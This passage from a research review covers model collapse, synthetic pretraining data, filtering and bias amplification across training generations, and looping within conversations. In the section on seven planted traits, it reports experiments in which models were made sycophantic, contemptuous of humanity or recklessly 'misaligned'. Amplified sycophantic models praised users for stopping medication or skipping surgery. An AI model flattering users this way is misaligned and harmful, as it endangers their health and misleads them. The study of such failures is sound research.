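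Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that much of the disagreement comes from conflicting definitions. They found eight or more, according to Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025). Some papers switch definitions partway through. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of *The Curse of Recursion*, where one mathematical result concerns an error that grows without limit. That fits neither the early phase of collapse (the loss of the tail) nor the late phase.

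Losing the tail is the definition that matters for the range of views in a model's output. Neither regression result measures this, because regressions don't produce opinions. A language model could lose many rare opinions while its average error stayed well within Gerstgrasser's bound.

### Where a fixed share of fresh data leads

A biased loop doesn't narrow forever if every generation trains on some fresh data. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) worked out exactly where such a loop ends up for diffusion models, which are mostly used for images.

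A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. The calculation becomes unstable near the end, so the software has to stop slightly early, which leaves a trace of noise in every image. A model trained on those images reproduces that trace and adds its own. This happens even if every model learns perfectly from unlimited data, so the change is systematic rather than random drift.

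Khelifa and colleagues prove that when a share α of the training data is fresh, the loop converges to a mixture of copies of the original data, in which a share α(1 − α)<sup>k</sup> has been through the model k + 1 times. With 10% fresh data, 10% of the final output has been through the model once, 9% twice and 8.1% three times, and the average is ten passes. With 50% fresh data, the average is two. With no fresh data, the output eventually becomes pure noise.

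Fine detail disappears first. Two neighbouring clusters in the original data merge into one in copies that have been through many passes, but stay separate in recent copies. Fresh data therefore determines how much detail the loop loses, but doesn't restore the original. Khelifa and colleagues show that the only complete fix is to reduce the bias itself, by stopping a little later in each generation.

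Their tests used artificial data and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Language models have no leftover noise of this kind, but a low temperature has a similar effect on text. In the table above, 10% fresh text left the smaller view at 5.5% instead of 40% for the same reason. Most of the corpus had been through the biased step many times.

### Rewriting human pages

In all these loops the model writes its text from scratch or from a short opening. Developers who make training data on purpose often give the model a complete human document and ask for a new version. The makers of one dataset, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens this way, according to Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*

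In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) prompted a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to rewrite pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The model either put each page into clear English like Wikipedia's or turned it into questions and answers. They lightly filtered the results, mixed them with ordinary web pages, and trained new models on the mixture.

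When a model rewrites existing pages, each new page takes its subject from its source. A model that writes freely covers subjects according to its own probabilities, so it might never mention a topic that has only twenty pages on the whole web. If those pages are about a village bypass, rewriting each one produces twenty new pages about the bypass. Even if only one page opposes the bypass, the model rewrites that one too. The model's tendencies still affect wording and emphasis, but they have much less influence on how often each subject appears.

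Kang and colleagues also tested text without this anchor. They gave the same model a few keywords from web pages and asked it to write textbook chapters, so most of the content had to come from the model.

In total they trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text. The two kinds of synthetic text gave quite different results:

- **Rephrased pages** did about as well as web pages when used alone. A mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web pages alone when the data budget was large.
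- **Textbook-style text** used alone gave a notably higher loss. A one-third share eventually beat plain web text, after about 20 billion tokens, but a two-thirds share did worse than plain web text.

The best share of rephrased text was around 30%. For textbook-style text it was often below 5% in the smaller models.

Kang and colleagues also extended their curves to estimate the loss each mixture would reach with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Nearly every mixture with synthetic text had a lower estimated loss than web text alone. This doesn't contradict Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem that any fixed synthetic share raises the lowest reachable loss, because the theorem assumes that the real training data comes from the same source as the test data. Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages and tested on other collections, including Wikipedia, so the web pages were also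 an imperfect match for the test data, and replacing some of them could help.

### What rephrasing narrows

The source page anchors the content only if the model sticks to it. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, checked this with the small open model OLMo2-1B-Instruct. One of their source pages mentions that the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, came from the US military in the 1950s and 1960s. In a faithful conversion, the question is where the method came from, and the answer is the one on the page.

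Only 35% of the untrained model's conversions were faithful. In 57%, the answer was wrong or unsupported by the page. Yu and Xiong then trained the model with rewards for faithfulness to the source, quality and usefulness, and the faithful share rose to 96%. Without the faithfulness reward, it reached only 55%.

They also tested whether plain rephrasing kept the overall spread of subjects. They sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning and checked which group each rewrite fell into. The trained model's rewrites stayed in the same group as the original 99% of the time, compared with 42% for the untrained model. But sorting into eight groups is a very coarse test, since two opposite opinions on the bypass would almost certainly share a group.

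Even a faithful rewrite can be more predictable than its source. Yu and Xiong used a model trained on human text to measure the perplexity of human pages and their rewrites. Before the rewriting model was trained for faithfulness, its rewrites had lower perplexities in a narrower range, without the long tail of surprising pages found in the human text. That training closed most of the gap, but not all of it.

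Some of the surprise that rewriting removes isn't worth keeping. In one of their examples, the rewrite deletes a stray chemical name that copying software had left in the middle of a sentence on a biology page. Perplexity can't distinguish such errors from an unusual style or thought. Kang and colleagues found a slightly smaller vocabulary in their synthetic text, but it's also unclear how much of that difference comes from losing errors and how much from losing unusual writing or ideas.

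Rewrites can also become too similar to one another, which Niklaus and colleagues call "template collapse". They asked several small models to turn web pages into maths problems with solutions. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same label, "Problem:". Outputs from another model, SmolLM2, had 1,897 different openings.

A shared label is trivial in itself, but it accompanied a difference in results. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored higher than those trained on Qwen 3's, averaging 16.6 against 14.5 across four rewriting formats. They did so even though, in a smaller sample, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution, while every Qwen 3 output had the requested problem and solution.

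Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of SmolLM2's output. They also mention that its training had included rewriting exercises, which alone could explain the difference. Across their data, more rigid formatting went with lower scores, but the correlation was weak, at −0.29.

Rewriting the same pages in the same way also stops helping. As Yu and Xiong's model trained, fewer and fewer of the original rewrites were useful to it, so they retrained the rewriter to target what the model had not yet learned. This kept the useful share higher. Combining plain rephrasing with conversion into other formats also helped, closing 79% of the gap between repeating a small corpus and having plenty of new human text. Conversion alone closed 41%, and rephrasing alone 29%.

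### Mixing the original pages back in

The rewrites work best alongside raw text. Niklaus and colleagues trained models on rewrites alone and on equal parts of rewrites and web pages. When the rewrites were tutorials, adding web pages raised the average score from 12.3 to 14.3. When they were maths problems, adding web pages barely changed the score (15.2 and 15.3). Most of the improvement came from tests of everyday language and common sense.

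*DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in two existing rewriting methods. RePro stays close to the source, while ReWire expands on it. The table shows accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions.

| Training text | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
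|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 52.6% | 27.8% |
| RePro rewrites only | 47.4% | 27.5% |
| ReWire rewrites only | 46.3% | 32.1% |

Huang and colleagues suspect that rewriting removes some of the variety and natural flow of web text. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

For smaller models, ReWire mixed its rewrites with an equal amount of raw text. When a quality classifier selected the best of both, the models beat those trained on raw text alone. With random selection, they scored close to the raw-text models or below them. Some human text is bad training data, so the advice to keep human text doesn't mean keeping all of it.

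The best share of rewritten text depends on what researchers measure. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80% rewritten text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary prose, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting pages as questions and tables may partly teach a model the format of those tests.

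Neither average loss nor benchmark scores would reveal that a model had lost an opinion. Suppose 1% of the test documents argue for an unusual view, and a model trained on rewrites has a 10% higher loss on them. The average loss would rise by only about 0.1%, which is less than the 0.41% by which Kang and colleagues' fitted curves missed the actual loss of their longest runs, a fit they considered precise. Benchmark questions have one right answer, so a model that can produce only one argument about the bypass can score as well as one that can produce twenty. We therefore don't know whether rephrased training data preserves the range of views, even where it clearly improves the model.

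These results also come from a single round. Kang and colleagues say that they didn't study several generations. Yu and Xiong updated their rewriter more than once, but every version worked from the original human pages. On the open web, a future rewriter will sometimes receive a page that an earlier one has already rewritten.

The more fresh human text each corpus contains, the less of it has been rewritten repeatedly. Suppose each new corpus is two thirds fresh human text and one third rewrites of pages from the previous corpus. In the long run, 67% of the text has never been rewritten, 22% has been rewritten once, and 11% more than once. If only one third is fresh, 44% of the text has been rewritten more than once. Developers can only control these shares if they can tell which pages people wrote, and a good rewrite is hard to recognise.

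## Filtering, preference training and the strengthening of opinions

People and software usually filter the text that passes from one generation of a model to the next. Editors reject drafts, search engines rank pages low, data teams discard documents that a quality classifier scores badly, and users click on the answer they prefer. Riis calls this selection, to distinguish it from drift, in which text is lost at random. Selection can preserve rare material or eliminate it. It is also the most obvious way for a model's slight leaning towards an opinion to become a strong one.

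Even a weak preference in the filter can make an opinion much rarer over repeated rounds. Suppose 60% of a model's answers favour closing the high street to cars and 40% oppose it, and a filter passes 50% of the answers in favour and 45% of those against. Each round then multiplies the odds in favour by 50/45, or about 1.11. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of opinions in the filtered answers, opposition falls from 40% to 19% after ten rounds and to 7.5% after twenty. A larger corpus wouldn't prevent this, just as it wouldn't prevent the narrowing caused by a low temperature.

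### What the filter asks for

Riis studied selection by adding lookahead to the same kind of word-counting program that retrained itself on Conan Doyle. Before choosing a word, the program works out which choices are likely to lead to an acceptable continuation several words later. Riis compares this to a chatbot that reasons or checks its drafts before answering, so that only the accepted version reaches the public.

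Lookahead is useful if the text contains patterns longer than the program's memory. For example, every opening bracket in a corpus might be closed exactly four words later. A program that uses only the previous two words can't reproduce that rule by itself, but one that also checks a few words ahead can favour continuations that follow it.

The outcome depends on the rule for publishing. If programs publish whatever they generate, Riis proves that the corpus can settle only when its longer patterns are those the short-memory program would produce anyway. Looking ahead then makes no difference, because there are no further patterns to find. If programs instead publish according to a standard of quality, correctness or novelty, the longer patterns can survive indefinitely.

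The proof assumes that the standard requires structure the short-memory program could not produce, and that it favours good text gradually rather than with a hard cut-off. At most L log<sub>2</sub> s bits of extra structure can survive for a program that looks L steps ahead with a vocabulary of s words.

A filter preserves the properties it selects for. Software tests and proof checkers select for long-range structure, because one wrong line can make a whole program or proof fail. There is no such test for an essay about the high street, and Riis warns that selection in open-ended prose may just reinforce patterns that social or editorial preferences already favour.

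The Doyle corpus gives a small example of the trade-off. When the filter favoured continuations for which the program still had full counts, the program could use its two-word memory for longer, but the text became more repetitive. Even a good filter can remove something useful. For example, publishing only finished proofs makes proofs easier to imitate, but hides the dead ends from which a later model could learn how to search for a proof. A later model trained on the published text also learns the filter's effect on word frequencies.

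### A filter with an incomplete reference set

Many filters compare new material with a reference set of real examples and keep the closest matches. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, examined what happens when the reference set covers only part of reality. Their motivating case is a hospital or bank that can't share its records and so checks synthetic data against its own. If the hospital has rarely seen a certain disease, a realistic synthetic record of a patient with it looks like a mistake.

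Qiao and colleagues analysed a model that fits a bell curve to an accumulating corpus. Without a filter, and with 200 samples per generation, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its original value. With a filter that keeps the samples nearest to some target, they prove that the centre of the curve moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, even though the original data stay in the corpus.

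Variance can fall quickly in a simple case where the target is at the centre of the bell curve, only the nearest quarter of the samples are kept, and sampling noise is ignored. The kept samples have only about 3% of the variance of the full set. If each generation adds one batch of them, equal in size to the original data, about half of the original variance remains after one generation, 10% after ten and 1% after a hundred.

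Qiao and colleagues then ran the loop with an image generator. They divided real images unevenly among ten parties, so that each party's reference set was skewed. In every generation, a selection rule kept a quarter of the images the model produced. The table gives recall after ten generations. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover.

| Selection rule | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | STL-10 (similar subjects) | CelebA (faces) |
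|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Nearest to the centre of one reference set | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching the spread of one reference set | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Scores from all ten parties | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, random selection preserved more variety than either filter with a single reference set. The filters did better on the other two collections, most clearly on faces. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a skewed sample resembles the rest. But on a measure of overall realism, both filters did worse than random selection on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10. When the reference sets were representative, the filters slowed the collapse as intended.

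The last row comes from a method that lets the ten parties judge images together without sharing their raw data. This helps because a valid image that looks odd to one party may look normal to another, but it would not help if most parties found the same valid images odd.

The experiment used pictures, so applying its result to opinions is an extrapolation. But a quality classifier trained on national newspapers as examples of good writing could plausibly have the same trouble with a sound argument that appears only in parish newsletters. The mathematics also applies to filters that people choose deliberately, such as keeping only the raters' favorite of several answers.

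### Copying a leaning or exaggerating it

Even without a filter, the way a model picks its answers can determine whether a bias grows. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who work in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to show which. A model that always gives the most probable label calls all of them nurses. If people post those labels online and the next model trains on them, the proportion of nurses in the data rises. A model that samples labels according to their probabilities calls a random two thirds of the women nurses, so the proportion stays the same.

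Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far a bias can grow when human data keep arriving. Suppose each model's output is at most δ more biased than its training data, and each round adds m human examples and k model-made ones to the corpus. The total increase can then never exceed

δ(m + k)/m.

With four model-made examples for every human one, an error of two percentage points per model can't build up to more than ten percentage points, however long the loop runs. This limit holds only if every model stays within the two-point error, and a model that always picks the most likely answer may exceed it. In one experiment, a language model continued toxic prompts and was retrained on the results. Toxicity and repetition both grew, but sampling was much more stable than beam search.

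Real fine-tuning doesn't copy a leaning perfectly, so the question is which way it errs.

### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with a wide range of attitudes. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They planted seven traits in open models from the Qwen and Llama families:

- a mystical, effusive manner
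- superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- contempt for humanity
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia
- "misalignment", for which the training examples were reckless financial advice

One sycophantic example congratulates a user on a plan to replace all their books with rocks.

To plant a trait, Roe and colleagues trained a model on a small set of machine-written examples. This seeded model then generated the training data for the next model, which did the same for the one after it, and so on. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait, and separately for coherence. The researchers counted a run as amplification only if its trait score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's, a threshold meant to be high enough that scoring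 noise would rarely reach it.

The simplest training method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given. In each cycle, a fresh copy of the original model trained on the previous model's replies to people asking for advice about work, health or life. With 250 or 1,000 replies per cycle, the mystical manner stayed about as strong as it began, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

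Smaller datasets gave erratic results. When Roe and colleagues planted superstitious optimism with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 replies per cycle, the trait grew. With 26 examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Two extra examples of a trait are unlikely to weaken it, so the growth looks more like an accident of a particular run.

Repeat runs partly support this. Roe and colleagues took settings that had produced amplification and changed only the random seeds of the later cycles. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs overall, but in 20 of 30 for hopelessness in the standard set-up and none of 20 for superstitious optimism. When they also retrained the seeded model, the trait grew in only one of 170 runs.

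That last figure overstates how fragile amplification is. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples could take a model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly. Many of the retrained models probably never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

In the second method, the models wrote documents instead of advice. They continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and later models trained on the results. Roe and colleagues tested three of the traits this way and found amplification in 12 of 270 trials: five for the mystical manner, five for Nvidia and two for misalignment. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment grew when each cycle used 30 documents but held steady or faded with 50. Some of the 12 cases recurred under slightly different training settings, so they weren't all flukes.

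When a trait grew strongly under either method, the writing usually deteriorated. Answers meant to express luck became strings of lucky emojis, and models with amplified hopelessness apologised in loops. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since people would notice and stop using such a model. Sycophancy is a worrying exception because the amplified models stayed fluent, even though they repeated the same forms of praise. They praised users for stopping medication or choosing essential oils over surgery.

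### Preference training and why restarting matters

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It can therefore push a model away from some answers as well as towards others. In Roe and colleagues' experiment, the newest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. This simulates a company whose users always prefer the latest version, a deliberately simple assumption.

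In the continual version, each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights. Superstitious optimism grew or held steady under most settings, and became extreme in some runs. The mystical manner also grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing.

Continual training strengthens a trait more than restarting from the original model does, because each cycle moves the model further from the original. Suppose 5% of answers show the trait at first, and each cycle of DPO triples the odds that an answer shows it. Under continual training, the share rises to 14%, 32%, 59% and 81% over four cycles. If training restarts from the original model each cycle, the share goes from 5% to 14% every time.

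Superstitious optimism also grew when Roe and colleagues took the rejected answers from the version before the one that wrote the chosen answers, instead of from the original model. A small difference between successive versions was enough to give the training a direction. Continual training on the model's own documents, with no rejected examples, produced no clear amplification, so carrying the weights forward is not sufficient by itself.

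Restarting also seems to work partly because each cycle is short. DPO's β setting controls the penalty for moving away from the starting weights. Let g be the difference in the log-odds of the trait between the model that wrote the chosen answers and the one that wrote the rejected answers. If training continued until the new model fitted the preferences perfectly, its log-odds of the trait would end up g/β above where they started.

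Roe and colleagues used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, so in theory even a restarted model should move at least 2.5 times as far from the original as its predecessor had. It didn't, presumably because each cycle was usually a single pass over only 40 to 160 pairs. A trait grew in only one restarted set-up, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate. This fits the explanation, though the growth stopped after the second cycle. Restarting may therefore not prevent such growth if a company trains much harder.

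Models at first became less predictable as their obsession grew. Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, and found that it rose in every run where superstitious optimism grew. In three runs with more extreme settings, it then dropped sharply after the second or third cycle, as the answers lost coherence.

The early rise probably occurs because DPO lowers the probability of the original model's standard answers. The model can bring golden threads and good fortune into advice about a failed driving test in many ways, and it does not yet consistently use one. Its wording therefore becomes less predictable even as its attitude becomes more uniform. A study that measured only token-level variety would report that the model had become more diverse.

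Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most of these runs, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. Continual preference training is therefore the most troubling of the three methods, because a model can become much more one-sided and still seem to work. Roe and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a plausible example outside the laboratory, since users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them.

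### Leanings that grew without preference training

Other experiments did find that ordinary retraining can strengthen a model's lean. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on political text it had written. They measured its lean with a benchmark based on US political news. The model moved further right with each cycle.

*Bias Amplification*, a summary from the researchers' company, Holistic AI, describes three remedies: overfitting, preservation and accumulation. None stopped the political lean from growing, even when the text itself didn't collapse. The researchers also found that different groups of neurons were responsible for the collapse and for the political shift. If so, a company could fix one problem and still have the other. Overfitting failed here, although Taori and Hashimoto had found that toxicity and repetition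 stayed much more stable in a model that overfits its training data.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender stereotypes about jobs. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then produced new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one, which left about half of the text human-written on average, or by writing a whole biography after seeing three real examples.

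To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they compared the model's accuracy for men and women. The table shows these gaps combined into one figure, in percentage points, where zero would mean equal accuracy. "Continual" means that each round continued from the last round's weights, and "restarted" means that each round went back to an earlier model.

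| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued biographies, continual | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued biographies, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, continual | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
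| Whole biographies, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

All four kinds of synthetic training widened the gender gap, while more rounds on the same human biographies in the human-only series did not. This is good evidence that the synthetic text caused the widening. In the continual series with continued biographies, the gap for nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in favour of women, and the gap for attorneys grew from 21 to 49 points in favour of men.

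It is weaker evidence that the effect builds from round to round. Much of the increase came in the first round, and the restarted series with continued biographies shows no clear trend after that. Gaps for individual professions also rose and fell. For physicians in the same continual series as the nurses, the gap went from 29 points to 15, 5, 44 and 12 over the five rounds. Proskurina and colleagues give one value for each round with no margin of error, so some smaller changes in the table could be noise.

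The series rises to 18.8 and then falls back to 13.5, but the model had also become less accurate by the last round. Its accuracy on the two-option job question had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, was down to the level of guessing. The fall is therefore not a recovery, since a model can treat men and women more equally when its answers get worse for everyone.

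Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before ordinary signs of collapse appear. After one round with continued biographies, the gap had already widened while the exam score had barely changed. The exam score fell later, but it also fell in the human-only series, from 42% to 35%, so synthetic text can't be the only cause. Perplexity improved throughout, but this is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because they measured it on each round's own training data, and machine-written text is easier to predict.

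Two other bias tests gave conflicting results, so whether a bias appears to grow can depend on the test. In the continual series with continued biographies, a measure of how unevenly the model rated gendered stereotypes doubled, but the share of sentence pairs in which it preferred the stereotypical version rose from 58% to 61% and then fell to 56%.

### How the human text sets the direction

A leaning can also shrink or change sides. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) started loops from five collections of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. In each generation, they trained a fresh model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on posts drawn from a growing pool, then added the model's own posts and new human ones to the pool. A larger model rated the political lean of the output.

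After 20 generations, the output from strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing starting collections had become more moderate. The output from a moderately left-wing collection had moved further left, and the output from a moderately right-wing collection had ended up on the left.

A single resting point slightly to the left of centre would produce all three effects. Output from either extreme would become more moderate as it approached that point. A series that started between the centre and the resting point would move left, and one that started just right of centre would cross to the left. A directed pull creates this pattern, with the human posts holding each series partly in place.

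Over the generations, the share of neutral tweets rose, the shares of extreme tweets on both sides fell, and the share of moderate tweets held steady. A study of bias would count the smaller average lean as an improvement, but the range of views also narrowed. In a study of perspective, that would be a loss, whatever one thinks of the extreme views.

Kovač and colleagues also examined which human texts are most vulnerable. They divided tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran the loop twice on each, once with one eighth of each generation's new material synthetic and once with one quarter. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more variety and quality. Better-written clusters tended to lose less, as did clusters with a wider range of meanings in several comparisons. These are correlations, so changing a cluster's vocabulary would not necessarily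 change how much it loses.

The effects mostly stayed within each kind of site. When one model trained on all three kinds, 18 of the 21 statistically significant links were between the human text from a site and the model's imitation of that site. The tone of political argument on Reddit could therefore narrow without much changing how the model writes an encyclopedia entry.

### Why the studies disagree

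Model size may matter, but it can't alone explain why biases grew in some studies more than in others. The growing biases came from GPT-2 and a model with half a billion parameters, while Roe and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion. But their document trials also included a model with 1 billion, and amplification was rare across the whole set. Kovač and colleagues' models were nearly as small as the two whose biases grew, yet their political lean shrank more often than it grew.

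The evidence is mixed on whether more data keeps traits from growing. In Roe and colleagues' imitation experiments, traits grew when there were only a few dozen examples, and more data made them stable. Proskurina and colleagues used tens of thousands of biographies, and the gender gap still grew. Both results make sense if the erratic traits were mostly drift and the gender gap came from a directed pull.

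The measures also use different thresholds. Under Roe and colleagues' definition, a trait that rose by ten points out of 100 would be stable, whereas Proskurina and colleagues treat a rise from 13 to 19 on a different scale as collapse. None of these studies counted how many distinct arguments remained on each side of a question.

The origin of the leaning may matter more. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the original models mostly lacked, so each restart brought back a model without the trait. Qwen already showed gender stereotypes before Proskurina and colleagues began, with a gap of 10.3 points, so each restart restored them. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason to expect this difference. Roe and colleagues summarise its result as showing that repeated training must amplify biases in the model's prior.

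On this account, retraining strengthens an opinion the model already leaned towards and weakens one added later, unless preference training keeps reinforcing it. The account would also fit Kovač and colleagues' resting point. A proper test would follow both kinds of opinion through the same loop, with the same model and amount of data. So far, each of these studies has followed only one kind.

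## A model reading its own earlier words in a conversation

A model can also become one-sided within a single conversation, without retraining, because its early replies stay in the prompt and can influence all the later ones.

### How earlier words change the next one

A language model predicts each token using attention, which weighs every earlier token in the prompt by its relevance to the current position and combines information from them. Those tokens include the model's own replies as well as the user's messages.

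Some parts of the model, called induction heads, specialise in copying. Ott describes them as circuits that continue patterns from earlier in the prompt. If "footfall" followed "high street" in the first reply, an induction head makes "footfall" more likely the next time "high street" appears.

An assumption can persist even when a model doesn't repeat its earlier words. Models learn from human writing, which is mostly consistent within a text. An article that opens by treating a car ban as a question of trade usually goes on to discuss shops. After writing such an opening, a model is therefore more likely to discuss shops and less likely to discuss deliveries or disabled visitors.

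The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows why the first choices could matter most. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly picks one of two arguments, A or B, with a probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has already used that argument. The first pick is equally likely to be A or B. If it is A, the chance of A next time rises from 50% to 67%. After ten picks, eight of them A, the chance of A is 75%, and another pick can only move it to 77% or 69%. In the long run, A's share settles at a level that depends mostly on early luck and could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

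### Sentences that reinforce themselves

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect for whole sentences in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters, fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of each token on each repetition. With "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" in the first copy of the sentence with its probability in the second. More than 90% of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they leveled off.

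Repeating even a string of random words made the model more likely to repeat it again. This probability rose faster for ordinary sentences, because they were more probable to begin with. Sentences that a model writes under greedy decoding should be especially prone to this for the same reason. One greedy output stated again and again that a lunar crater lies "on the southern edge of the northern highlands". However, the researchers supplied the repeated sentences in the measurements, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having written the text.

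Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that such loops became rarer as models grew and their training data improved. The loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. On competition maths problems with greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in a loop in 30% of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it had trained on, looped in 4%. In one case, the researchers gave QwQ-32B the small model's workings from just before a loop began, and QwQ-32B made progress instead of looping.

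Some repetition comes from a model's weights rather than from rereading its own words. Pipis and colleagues trained a model to find paths through small networks and recorded its two most probable moves each time it returned to the same fork. The top move stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits, perhaps because the model's earlier choice was in the prompt. But the second move stayed the same on 60% of visits, and this can't be explained by rereading an earlier choice, because the model never takes its second choice under greedy decoding.

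Commercial models also loop, but less often. For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 tasks likely to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each looped on about 5% of them, compared with 62% for the worst small open model. Neither Claude nor Gemini looped on a standard maths competition.

Duan and colleagues found that models caught in loops of repeated statements had begun restating the same few ideas in different words before they repeated themselves exactly. A check for repeated wording would have detected the problem late.

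### Early guesses that persist

Most conversations never reach exact repetition. More often, the model guesses wrong and builds on that guess in later replies. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One maths problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions the hourly rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries.

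Models scored on average 39% lower when they got the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. Dividing the instruction into pieces did little harm by itself, since models that received all the pieces in one list kept 95% of their original score. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable when the information was spread over just two messages.

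Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times, and a model's good and bad runs on the same task were typically about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. Its best runs scored only 16% lower than its best runs with complete instructions. One would expect this pattern if luck in the first replies shapes the rest of the conversation. Setting the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user, to reduce randomness, still left a gap of around 30 points.

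Models often gave a full answer too early and filled the gaps with guesses. In programming and maths, conversations averaged 31 points when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64 when it first did so in the last fifth. Models also tended to patch their earlier answers instead of starting again. Even their correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete instructions. Early attempts and low scores are only correlated, and some problems may lead to both.

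The summary task comes closest to measuring a narrowing of perspective. Each message added new documents, and the model updated its summary to include them. By the eighth message, 20% of its citations were to the newest documents and only 8% were to those from the second message. The first documents also got more attention than those in the middle. A view found only in a middle document could therefore drop out of the summary even though the document was still in the prompt.

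Researchers disagree about the cause of the overall drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models keep their abilities but misread what the user wants. It reports that a method aimed at this misreading greatly reduces the drop.

### Taking the earlier replies out

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a model's own words cause the trouble by removing them. The researchers first repeated the split-instruction test on five models, some of them newer. All five still did worse, by between 0.14 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.22 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced every earlier reply in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again.

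Removing the models' replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577. That recovered only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions, which was about 0.19, so on balance the models' own words were a minor cause of the loss.

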